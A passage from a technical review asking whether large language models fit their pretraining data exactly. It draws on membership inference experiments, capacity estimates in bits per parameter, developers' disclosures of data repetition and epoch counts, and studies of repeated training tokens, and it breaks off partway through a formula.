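The simplest membership inference attack classifies a passage as training data if the model's loss on it is low. This attack would be almost perfect against a language model that interpolates its training data, because the model's loss would be much lower on training passages than on held-out ones. If the attack fails, the model has not interpolated its typical training passage, though it may still retain traces that the attack is too crude to detect.

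Many early reports of high success were misleading. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular test that compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, learned how the articles changed over time and so recognized 94.7 percent of the training articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others.

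To avoid this, Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint from more than 95 percent of the way through the first epoch and compared text the model had already trained on with text that came later in the shuffled training order. They tested Pythia models, whose training data is public, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing. The simple loss attack never exceeded 0.513, which is very hard to reconcile with interpolation.

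These attacks have trouble because some passages are much easier to predict than others, whether or not the model has seen them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, corrected for this by training 128 reference models on random halves of the data, which let them estimate the loss on any passage for models that had trained on it and models that had not. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 against models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter. The AUC did not rise or fall steadily with size. It was highest for the 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the largest.

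A 44-million-parameter model trained for one pass over its full dataset had an AUC of 0.620. The same architecture trained for two passes over half the data, for the same total number of tokens, had an AUC of 0.744.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the size of the trace in a randomized experiment. The Allen Institute for AI had trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens and then on 50 billion more in a final stage. Banaei and colleagues repeated that final stage with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in a few thousand documents. They chose these at random, one from each pair of documents matched by source, length and difficulty. The institute's original model, trained without the swapped-in documents, served as the control.

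Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, training once on one document from each pair lowered its loss by 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's. The document used in training improved more in 85.4 percent of pairs, so the effect is real. But it would lower a loss of 2 nats per token only to about 1.98, which is far from an exact fit. With the institute's run as a reference model, an attack to distinguish seen documents from unseen ones had an AUC of 0.767. A single threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents caught only 3.8 percent of seen ones. Without a reference model, the best attack had an AUC of 0.566.

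Checkpoints saved during training show how much of the model's gain on a document is later lost. For documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates, the gain was 0.084 nats per token at the next checkpoint, and at most 21 percent of the peak gain remained at the end. For documents inserted after update 20,000, the gain was only 0.022 because the learning rate was close to zero, but up to 82 percent of it remained. Text from early in the main pretraining run is followed by trillions of tokens, rather than the billions in this experiment, so the model may well retain less of the gain on it, although the experiment did not test this.

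The model's loss also fell on documents outside the training set. About 90 percent of the inserted tokens came from scientific papers on arXiv. Loss fell by 0.042 nats per token on unseen arXiv papers, and by a further 0.023 on papers in the training set, so nearly two thirds of the improvement on a training paper also appeared on unseen papers. Updates that follow the true loss on average and fit their own batch slightly would produce roughly this result, though Banaei and colleagues cannot fully separate the shared gain from hardware differences between the two runs.

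None of these models has more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones could be either easier or harder to attack. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models are easier to attack when the dataset is held fixed. However, the advantage on seen text shrinks as the number of tokens per parameter grows. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses small models to fit a formula that combines model capacity and dataset size. The formula predicts that most modern language models train on too much data for reliable membership inference on an average example. Although this is an extrapolation, it suggests that a frontier model is very unlikely to fit the average passage in its pretraining data exactly.

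### Passages that come back

In the OLMo experiment, documents seen once had a mean gain of 0.02 nats per token. The gains form one broad distribution with a standard deviation of 0.031 and no separate group of memorized documents, which suggests that the mean gain does not come from a few documents that the model fitted perfectly.

If a near-copy of a document appears later in the same pass, the weights already depend on most of its content. Independence then fails for that text just as it would in a second epoch, even though the developer counts only one. Banaei and colleagues inserted edited versions of Wikipedia pages already in the training data. They could distinguish these from similar pages that were left out, with an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.767 for new documents. The trace also grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 nats per token for arXiv papers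 inserted 32 times.

Whether fitting such text counts as overfitting depends on why it recurs. If the copies are an accident of how the developer collected the data, the model is fitting its sample rather than $P$. But a standard software license or a famous speech recurs because people keep reproducing it, and it will appear in new text too. Its repetition therefore reflects $P$, and the model with the lowest true loss would recite it almost word for word once the opening made clear what it was. Minimizing the true loss thus requires a nearly exact fit to passages like these, though it gives a model no reason to fit its whole training set exactly.

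## How much a model can store compared with what it is trained on

Comparing a model's capacity with its training data is a way to reason about models larger than those in the single-pass experiments. Capacity is the number of bits the model can store, and the training data is measured by the number of bits in the text that remain unpredictable even to a good language model.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

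Morris and colleagues measure storage by compression. If a model gives a token probability $p$, a standard coding method can encode the token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The model's total loss on a passage, converted from nats to bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits), is therefore about the length of a message from which anyone with the model could rebuild the passage. This message is shorter when the model has memorized more of the passage.

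General ability also shortens it. A model that can do arithmetic will compress the digits of $2^{100}$ without having seen them before. Morris and colleagues therefore separate generalization, which is information about the process that produces the text, from unintended memorization, which is information about the particular sample. They estimate the second with a reference model that stands in for the process. If $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to passage $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's, the unintended memorization of $x$ is

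$$\max\big(0,\ \log_2 \hat p(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Training on random strings separates storage from generalization, because seeing one string doesn't help a model predict another. Each string in the main experiment had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. A model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits only if it has stored information about that string. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits to encode the string, so it has stored the other 640.

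Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers, with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, for a million steps on datasets of increasing size. The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total amount stored rose to a plateau, after which adding more strings meant that the models stored less of each one on average. The plateau was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When the researchers varied the length of the strings, they predicted the stored total with an average error of 1.7 percent by assuming that a model stores either the whole dataset or its full capacity, whichever is smaller.

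Numerical precision made little difference. Models with 16-bit parameters stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83, or 9 percent more. Architecture mattered somewhat more, with the 16-bit models ranging from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

These are all lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss parameter settings that store more. Morris and colleagues also prove an upper bound for any training method. Total unintended memorization can't exceed the information in the parameters, which is 16 bits each for 16-bit parameters.

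### Text at the capacity limit

They then repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, after removing duplicates. The reference was now a model trained on the whole collection, either the same size as the test model or larger. As the dataset grew, unintended memorization rose until the test model was roughly full and then declined. Morris and colleagues say the model then replaces details of individual passages with reusable patterns. But some of the decline comes from the measure, which counts a passage only where the test model predicts it better than the reference does. A small model trained on a lot of text rarely predicts a passage better than a large one.

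The held-out loss showed double descent as the dataset grew, whereas most double-descent curves vary the size of the model. The loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded that capacity, at around 100,000 passages, depending on the model. The interpolation threshold for text was therefore close to the one calculated from the capacity measured on random strings. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalization. The same peak appeared with random strings, on which no model can do better than uniform guessing, so in that case at least, the peak must reflect overconfident predictions.

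Models memorized some passages more than others. Morris and colleagues describe one model as trained past its capacity on English text. Of the 20 passages it memorized most, 17 contained other languages, mainly Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. A model can therefore fit a few unusual passages closely even when it is far too small for its dataset.

### The comparison in numbers

Comparing a frontier model's capacity with its training data requires an estimate of the information in an average token of training text. The calculations below assume 2.4 bits, which corresponds to a held-out loss of 1.66 nats. This figure is not a measurement, and the true value depends on the tokenizer, the text and how well the model has learned the language. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token, but they don't explain how they arrived at that size.

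Their example of a modern model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The second case is Laguna M.1, a large sparse coding model with 225.8 billion parameters, trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The third is a fine-tuning set of 400 samples, assumed to be 1,000 tokens each. Everything in the table is calculated from these figures and assumptions.

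| Model and data | Storage at 3.6 bits per parameter | Information at 2.4 bits per token | Information divided by storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 29 billion bits | 36 trillion bits | 1,250 |
| 226 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 813 billion bits | 72 trillion bits | 89 |
| 8 billion parameters, 400 samples | 29 billion bits | 1 million bits | 1/30,000 |

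On these assumptions, a model can store 1.5 distinct tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter and Laguna M.1 on about 133, so both were trained on far more data than they can store. Pretraining at this scale does not meet the second condition for the benign-overfitting results, that the model has enough capacity to fit its sample.

The shortage of storage also limits how far training loss can drop below held-out loss. If the 8-billion-parameter model used all of its storage for training text, its training loss would be lower by 0.0019 bits per token, or 0.0013 nats. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the size of OLMo 2 1B and its main training run, the limit is about 0.0006 nats per token. Banaei and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.022 nats on this model, which is 35 times that limit. The model cannot keep a gain that large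 across the whole corpus, so it must lose most of it on most documents.

An 8-billion-parameter model could still store about 12 billion tokens exactly, if it stored nothing else. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, so all of it would fit in principle. The ratio of 1,250 rules out an exact fit to the whole corpus, but not to a small, favored part of it.

The token count overstates the information in Laguna M.1's corpus. Poolside reports that it substantially reduced the repetition of small high-quality datasets for its next model, so M.1's 30 trillion tokens include repeats, which add nothing new to store. Part of the corpus was synthetic, and synthetic text may be easier to predict than human writing. But the corpus would fit within the model's storage capacity only if it contained no more information than 340 billion ordinary tokens, about a ninetieth of its nominal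 size.

The conclusion also doesn't depend much on the constant of 3.6 bits per parameter. To fit their corpora exactly at 2.4 bits per token, Llama 3 8B would have to store 4,500 bits per parameter and Laguna M.1 about 320, but a 16-bit parameter can hold only 16. Even if every bit of every parameter stored training text, exact fitting would require the average token to have less than 0.009 bits of uncertainty for Llama and 0.12 bits for Laguna, and human text is much less predictable than that.

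### Other estimates of the constant

Estimates of capacity are lower for facts than for random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with randomly chosen attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, which was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. The largest dataset contained about a billion bits of facts, which implies a model of roughly half a billion parameters, far more than the 20 million in the random-string experiments. Compressing the trained models to 8 bits per parameter lost none of the stored facts, but compressing them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

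Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they tuned and trained their models too little. They trained very small transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact as many as 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest network that answered every question correctly. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of parameters outside the embedding table (which holds a list of numbers for each vocabulary item) grew much more slowly than the dataset.

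If large models followed that pattern, they could store far more than 3.6 bits per parameter. But most of the information must have been in the table, which had a row for every person or thing in the dataset and made up 99 percent of all parameters. The largest dataset amounts to about 700,000 bits, and the network that memorized it had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. Those parameters would each have had to store 152 bits, but a 32-bit number can hold only 32. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, capacity levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

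The lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from research on grokking, in which a network fits its training set long before it does well on new examples. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured it on random labels, using small networks of about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They trained the networks with strong weight decay and dropout, both of which make memorizing harder. They describe the figure as what these networks stored under that training, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

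A constant of 2 would raise the ratio for Llama 3 8B from 1,250 to 2,250, and a constant of 0.785 would raise it to about 5,700. The model could still store the 400 fine-tuning samples thousands of times over. The choice of estimate therefore affects predictions of how much a model knows, but hardly changes the conclusion about whether it can fit its pretraining data exactly.

Applying any of these constants to frontier models is an extrapolation. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or training setups. They checked larger models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, only indirectly, by using the constant to predict the success of membership inference. The predictions were off by 0.4 to 9.3 percentage points. The 16-bit ceiling is a safer basis for the conclusion about pretraining because it follows from the size of the stored model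 and doesn't depend on an experiment.

### Counting parameters in sparse models

In a sparse model, each token passes through only a few of many experts. Laguna M.1 uses 23.4 billion of its 226 billion parameters for each token. If only these active parameters counted towards capacity, its training data would be about 850 times its storage capacity instead of 89 times.

The evidence favors counting nearly all of the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced parts of their networks with 32 experts per layer, so that each token used 8.8 percent of the parameters, a slightly smaller share than in Laguna M.1. Capacity per parameter, counting the whole network, was only 1.3 times lower than in dense models when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times lower when each appeared 100 times. Dividing Laguna M.1's capacity by 1.3 gives a ratio of about 115.

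*Mixture of Parrots (2024)* gives a theoretical argument that splitting a network into experts saves computation without saving much storage. To memorize $n$ examples, a network with $K$ experts needs about $n + K$ parameters in total, up to logarithmic factors, but only about $n/K + K$ of them need to be active for a given input. A dense network needs about $n$ parameters and uses all of them for every input.

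Released models provide some evidence too. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on up to 1,400 factual questions that ranged from common knowledge to the research of little-cited computer scientists. Among sparse models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 percent. This is a correlation across models with different training data, and recalling a fact requires much less than fitting the passages that contain it. Still, the result agrees with the controlled experiments.

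### Why a model with room may not fit

Even in the capacity experiments, training sometimes ended before the model reached its capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained one model on their largest set, 8 million random strings, it stored only about 55 percent of what it had stored from smaller sets. They had trained it on each string about 256 times and expect that it would have stored more with further training.

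Allen-Zhu and Li found the same for facts. Their models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and stored only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. When seven eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text about random people, most of whom appeared less than once on average, the models learned almost nothing about those people, yet the amount they stored about the people in the other eighth after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Web text contains plenty of such irrelevant material. But a fact such as a country's capital may appear thousands of times in one pass over the web, in different words each time, so a model can store it without fitting any of the passages exactly.

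The time needed to memorize rises steeply as a dataset takes up more of a model's capacity. For random labels, Song and Ye fitted the curve

$$\text{epochs to reach 99 percent training accuracy} \approx 12.1\, e^{11.1 f},$$

where $f$ is the share of the capacity that the dataset would fill, between about 0.02 and 0.5 in their experiments. At 2 percent the formula gives 15 epochs, and at 50 percent about 3,100. The numbers belong to tiny networks under one training recipe, but they illustrate why a dataset that technically fits may be out of reach of a normal training run.

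Spare capacity does not determine how a model comes to fit its data. Some of Song and Ye's networks had more than enough capacity to memorize a training set of modular division problems, but they did well on new examples just as early as on the training examples because generalizing was faster for them than memorizing. Modular division has no noise, so a network that learns the rule also gets every training example right. Text contains noise, which a model can fit only by storing it. Storing 400 fine-tuning samples takes trivial capacity, so whether a model fits them exactly depends on how long and how hard developers train on them.

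## How often released models saw their training data

The results on benign overfitting come from models that trained on the same examples many times. Pretraining is closer to this the more often a model trains on each document. The total token count that developers usually publish doesn't show how often that was. Fifteen trillion training tokens could be 15 trillion distinct tokens used once, or 3 trillion used five times.

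The number of passes also differs between sources within a single run. Developers decide what share of the mixture each source gets, and a small source with a large share has to repeat. If a source holds $U$ unique tokens and supplies a share $w$ of all $T$ training tokens, then

$$\text{passes over the source} = \frac{wT}{U}.$$

Upsampling means giving a source more than its natural share, which pushes this number up.

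GPT-3 is an early example with unusually full records. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) lists five sources totaling 499 billion tokens. Training used 300 billion tokens, so the model saw each token less than once on average. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and a collection of web pages linked from Reddit 2.9 times, but less than half of the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

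By these figures, GPT-3 saw about 238 billion distinct tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, just under the estimated 1.5 tokens per parameter that a model can store. So it may have had just enough capacity to fit all its training data, although Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi classed it as too small to do so. But it clearly lacked repetition, since it saw most of its text only once. Developers have since trained models on far more text per parameter, which makes an exact fit harder, but some of them also repeat text more.

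### What developers have disclosed

Most later reports disclose less than the GPT-3 paper did. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) and *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, Moonshot AI, 2025) give total token counts but not the number of unique tokens or the number of passes over each source. Four other reports from 2025 and 2026 are more informative.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) covers a sparse model with 400 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists how many times each source was repeated for a model named Soofi S. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models called Loopie on the same web text four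 times.

The table combines these disclosures with those of Poolside. B stands for billion, T for trillion, and a dash means no figure. Some entries are simple calculations from the published numbers. The Soofi S and Loopie rows cover only the first and largest stage of pretraining.

| Model | Year | Parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Unique tokens | Epochs of the mixture | Passes over the most repeated source |
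|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175B | 300B | 499B | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04T (32B) | 15.5T | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 32B | 5.5T | under 5.9T | 0.9 | above 1 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400B (13B) | 17T | – | 0.85 | – |
| Laguna M.1 | 2026 | 226B (23B) | over 30T | about 27T | 1.1 on average | – |
| Soofi S | 2026 | 32B (3B) | 20T | about 12T | 0.87 | at least 7.3 |
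| Loopie 20B | 2026 | 20B (2B) | 2.3T | 570B | 4 | 4 |

Every model with a figure in the table, except Loopie, made roughly one pass or less over its training mixture. The last column shows why this number can be misleading.

### What one epoch of a mixture can hide

Suppose a developer combines 5.4 trillion tokens of web text with six copies of a 100-billion-token encyclopedia. A model that trains once on the resulting 6 trillion tokens has completed one epoch, but it has trained on the encyclopedia six times. The encyclopedia makes up less than 2 percent of the unique text but 10 percent of the training tokens.

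Soofi S is the best-documented real case. It has 31.6 billion parameters, of which about 3.2 billion are active for each token. Droste and colleagues built a pool of 23.05 trillion tokens for the main phase by multiplying each source by a chosen number of epochs, then trained on 20 trillion tokens from it. By the usual count, this is less than one epoch. But the pool included the best tiers of web text three times, mathematical web pages four times, a synthetic collection on science and reasoning five times, and the best tenth of a German web crawl 8.4 times. Because training stopped after 87 percent of the pool, the model made about 7.3 passes over the German text.

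The average is harder to work out. Droste and colleagues give 16.35 trillion raw tokens for this phase, but that total seems to include three pools of medium-quality web text, totaling 4.3 trillion tokens, that they listed but left out by giving them a multiplier of zero. Without these pools, about 12 trillion distinct tokens remain, and the model trained on each about 1.7 times on average. The figures are approximate because they come from the descriptions of the individual datasets, whose creators used different tokenizers.

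Developers can also reuse sources in a later phase. They commonly finish pretraining with an annealing phase, in which the learning rate falls and the mixture shifts to better text. Soofi S trained on 6.58 trillion tokens in this phase, drawn from a pool of 6.30 trillion that again included the science and reasoning collection. Over both phases, the model made about 5.4 passes over that collection. Droste and colleagues tried to limit this repetition by cutting most repeated sources to a single epoch and replacing others, such as the German crawl, with newer versions.

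Shortage of text doesn't fully explain the repetition, because some developers chose to repeat better text rather than use more text of lower quality. Droste and colleagues left out trillions of tokens of medium-quality text while repeating better text several times. The Olmo 3 mixture comes from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, so Ettinger and colleagues left out at least 3 trillion of them, yet they upsampled other documents according to quality.

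Poolside later doubted this choice. It trained Laguna M.1 and its smaller successor, XS.2, on more than 30 trillion tokens each, from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens. If training had spread evenly over the pool, almost 90 percent of the tokens would have been new. But Poolside had filtered the web data for M.1 strictly and set the mixture by hand, and it reports "excessive repetition in high-value subsets" as one of two bottlenecks. For XS.2 it kept more web data, and its new filter recovered roughly a third of the high-quality documents the old rules had removed. Poolside doesn't report how many passes either model made over its data.

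Even most of the favored sources are too large to fit exactly. The science and reasoning collection alone has 271 billion tokens, while Soofi S could store only about 47 billion ordinary tokens. Synthetic text may be more predictable than human writing, but it would have to be almost six times more predictable for the collection to fit, and that would leave no capacity for the other sources. A source of a few billion tokens, such as one language's Wikipedia, would fit easily.

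### Duplicates that remain in the data

Developers calculate the number of passes from the number of unique tokens, which depends on how thoroughly they looked for copies. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web several times a year, so a page that stays online for a few years can appear in many snapshots, often with small changes. Developers can deduplicate the data (remove copies) within each snapshot or across the whole collection.

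Poolside removes near-copies within each snapshot but keeps those that recur in other snapshots. It found that this improved scores on knowledge benchmarks, which it attributes to recurring pages being more likely to contain relevant facts. Its 27 trillion unique tokens therefore include text that the model trained on several times in slightly different versions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built tools to deduplicate trillions of tokens globally, then repeated documents according to their quality. The developers therefore chose what to repeat, whereas Poolside's repeats depend on which pages stayed online.

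Copies can also enter through overlapping datasets. Soofi S trained on three successive releases of Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's filtered version of Common Crawl. Droste and colleagues list these releases as separate sources. The high-quality tier has 553 billion tokens in the first release and 614 billion in the second, and each went into the pool three times. The similar sizes suggest that the second release contains much of the first. If it does, the model trained on many of those pages about five times, and the true number of distinct tokens is below 12 trillion.

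A small number of heavily copied documents has little effect on the average number of passes. If all documents are the same length, and one in a thousand has 100 near-copies while the rest appear once, the copied documents make up 9 percent of the training tokens, but the average is only 1.1 passes. A model can therefore average close to one pass and still train very heavily on a small part of the corpus. Such heavily copied passages are also the ones that researchers can most easily extract word for word.

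### Paraphrases in place of repeats

Developers increasingly have a language model rewrite good text so that they can train on it more without repeating it. A web page may become a set of questions and answers, a lesson or a summary. Sirovatka and colleagues report that DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data for Trinity Large, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. If all the synthetic tokens went into the model's 20-trillion-token mixture, they made up about 40 percent of it. For Laguna XS.2, Poolside used rephrasing to cut repetition of its smaller high-quality datasets. Synthetic text supplied about 13 percent of that model's mixture, or roughly 4 trillion tokens, from a pool of 4.4 trillion, so Poolside could avoid repeating any of it.

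The number of rewrites per document can be very large. One of the datasets used to train Soofi S is the German part of a collection called SYNTH. The whole collection has about 80 million samples, totaling more than 41 billion words, from only 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, which is about 1,350 samples per article.

The Kimi Team compared rephrasing with repetition by training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and testing it on short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8 percent after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 percent after ten passes over a single paraphrase, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten paraphrases. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the text at all, and using ten paraphrases instead of one added only 1.5 points. This is weak evidence that variety itself matters much, at least for recalling facts.

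A paraphrase counts as a repeat for learning facts, because it contains the same birth date or chemical formula, but mostly not for interpolation, because its wording and sequence of contexts are different. A model could reproduce one version perfectly and still give only moderate probabilities to the words of another.

Rephrasing a document moves a model further from interpolation than repeating it does, as a rough calculation shows. A 1,000-token document with 2.4 bits of information per token takes 2,400 bits to store, however many times the model trains on it. Suppose that instead of training on the original ten times, the model trains once on the original and once on each of nine paraphrases, and that each paraphrase adds one bit per token beyond the original. An exact fit to all ten versions then takes 11,400 bits, almost five times as much.

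The line between rephrasing and repetition is not sharp, because a light edit, like those Banaei and colleagues made to Wikipedia pages, leaves long runs of the original in place. Translation leaves much less. Droste and colleagues added machine translations of English web pages to their German data, and these share almost no tokens with the originals. Developers also repeat their paraphrases. Soofi S's pool contained two copies of most of the rephrased high-quality web text, so rephrasing had added text but had not ended the repetition.

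### Training losses compared with zero

Training loss would be the most direct evidence, but developers rarely publish a final value. Sirovatka and colleagues and Droste and colleagues show the loss as a curve. The loss of Soofi S falls sharply when annealing begins, which Droste and colleagues attribute to the switch to a different dataset. Switching to text that is easier to predict can lower the loss even if the model doesn't fit any particular passage more closely.

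Brown and colleagues fitted a curve relating validation loss to training compute. At GPT-3's level, it gives a loss of about 1.73 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 18 percent for the correct token. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to several hundred training runs and estimated that the loss on their data would level off at 1.69 nats even with unlimited parameters and text. A model that interpolated a large web corpus would have a loss of 0.02 or less, which corresponds to a probability of at least 98 percent.

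These losses are for new text, but a model's capacity limits how much lower its loss on training text can be. Kimi K2 has the most parameters per training token of the recent models in the table, and even its limit is only about 0.17 nats if all 15.5 trillion tokens were distinct. If training used each token twice on average, the limit would be 0.33 nats, far too small to bring a loss of well over 1 nat close to zero. For Soofi S, the limit is less than 0.01 nats.

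Loopie provides a more direct test, since Gao and colleagues repeated an entire corpus. Their first stage used about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text for four epochs, because they had found in earlier work that several passes over good data could beat one pass over a larger, worse collection. Their two models have 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, which gives 95 and 28 unique tokens per parameter. A model can store only 1.5 tokens per parameter, so neither could have fitted this corpus exactly, however many times it trained on it. Gao and colleagues report no overfitting from repeated passes in this kind of training.

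After annealing, they trained the models on another 2 trillion tokens of instructions, reasoning, code and mathematics, making about ten passes over roughly 200 billion tokens. They call this supervised pretraining. Like ordinary fine-tuning, it computes the loss only on the answer tokens, but it does so on a scale typical of pretraining, with at least 128 million tokens in each update.

From the second pass on, the logged loss measures how well the model fits text it has already seen. If a model had nearly memorized the data in the first pass, its loss would drop abruptly at the start of the second. Gao and colleagues report that the 6-billion-parameter model's loss declined smoothly over all ten passes, and that the training and evaluation losses nearly coincide.

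The second result is stronger because a gap near zero rules out interpolation when the data are noisy. It would be weaker evidence if the evaluation examples closely resembled the training examples, which is a real possibility with synthetic data. Gao and colleagues suggest that averaging over so many examples in each update prevents the model from specializing in any of them. The model may also be too small to store the data. At 2.4 bits per token, the 200 billion tokens contain about 22 times as much information as it can store, although reasoning text probably has fewer bits per token.

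### What this suggests about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish epoch counts, data mixtures or final training losses for their leading models. Developers that release a model's weights may not publish such details either. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, but Gao and colleagues list its number of pretraining tokens as unknown when they compare it with Loopie.

We can therefore only infer how closed models were trained from the open ones, which may differ in size and in how much their developers repeat data. Still, a closed model would have to differ greatly from the open ones to interpolate its pretraining data. A model trained on 12 trillion distinct tokens, the estimate for Soofi S, would need about 8 trillion parameters just to store them. It would probably also need many more passes over the data than any developer has disclosed. Even 256 passes over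 Morris and colleagues' largest set of random strings did not fill a small model's storage, while the highest figure for any source in the table is about 7 passes. Larger models may memorize in fewer passes, so the argument from passes is weaker than the one from capacity.

A laboratory could also train a very large model on many passes over a small corpus, and nothing published rules this out. But it would give up trillions of tokens of usable text, and Poolside's experience with M.1 suggests that developers notice the drawbacks of heavy repetition and work to reduce them. Closed models are more likely to differ in how often their developers repeat small, valuable sources. A model with a trillion parameters could store around 1.5 trillion tokens, more than enough for every source that a developer might want to repeat ten or twenty times. If a closed model fits any of its pretraining text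 almost exactly, that text most likely comes from these sources.

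## Experiments that repeat pretraining data on purpose

Released models stay far from an exact fit, so their training records can't show what happens when a language model reaches one. Researchers have tested this by training small models on a limited amount of text, sometimes repeated hundreds of times. If overfitting is benign for language models, held-out loss should stay low as training loss approaches zero.

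### Early results on repetition

Two early studies seemed to conflict. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and found that repeating text for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as using fresh text at equal compute. Danny Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated only a small part of the data and found much more harm. An 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1 percent of the data 100 times performed no better than a model half its size, although 90 percent of its training tokens were unique.

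Muennighoff's group also fitted a formula that counts each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one. The fraction shrinks with each epoch but never falls below zero, so in this formula extra epochs can't raise held-out loss. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff's group knew some runs did get worse and left most of them out of the fit. The finding about four epochs still holds, but the formula can't reliably predict what happens near an exact fit.

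### The value and cost of a repeated token

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compares training runs that repeat data with one-epoch runs. Its main experiment trained 175 models, with 23 million to 361 million non-embedding parameters, on web text from Common Crawl. The runs used 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs, without weight decay or dropout. The paper reports held-out loss in bits per byte of text. At about 4.5 bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 nats per token.

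A model with $N$ parameters that makes $R$ epochs over $U$ unique tokens trains on $D = RU$ tokens in total. Chai and Xiong compare it with two one-epoch models of the same size. The first trains on the same $U$ tokens, so the comparison measures what the extra epochs gained. The second uses the same compute to train on $D$ fresh tokens, which lets them measure what the repeated run lost by not having new text.

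To find the value of a repeated token, let $U_{\text{eq}}$ be the number of fresh tokens with which a one-epoch model would reach the same held-out loss as the repeated run. Then

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

is the average worth of a repeated token, where 1 means as good as fresh and 0 means worthless. For example, a 59-million-parameter model that made two epochs over 25 billion tokens did as well as one epoch over an estimated 46.2 billion. The 25 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth about 21.2 billion fresh ones, so $\eta$ is 0.85. Such estimates are delicate where the loss curve is flat. Changing this model's loss by 0.002 bits per byte either way moves $\eta$ anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

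Across the main experiment, a token repeated in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens on average. Further epochs lowered this average, $\eta$, most quickly when there were few training tokens per parameter. After eight epochs, $\eta$ was zero or negative at 5 training tokens per parameter but about 0.65 at 300.

The cost relative to fresh text follows a simple formula:

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\,\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{U}.$$

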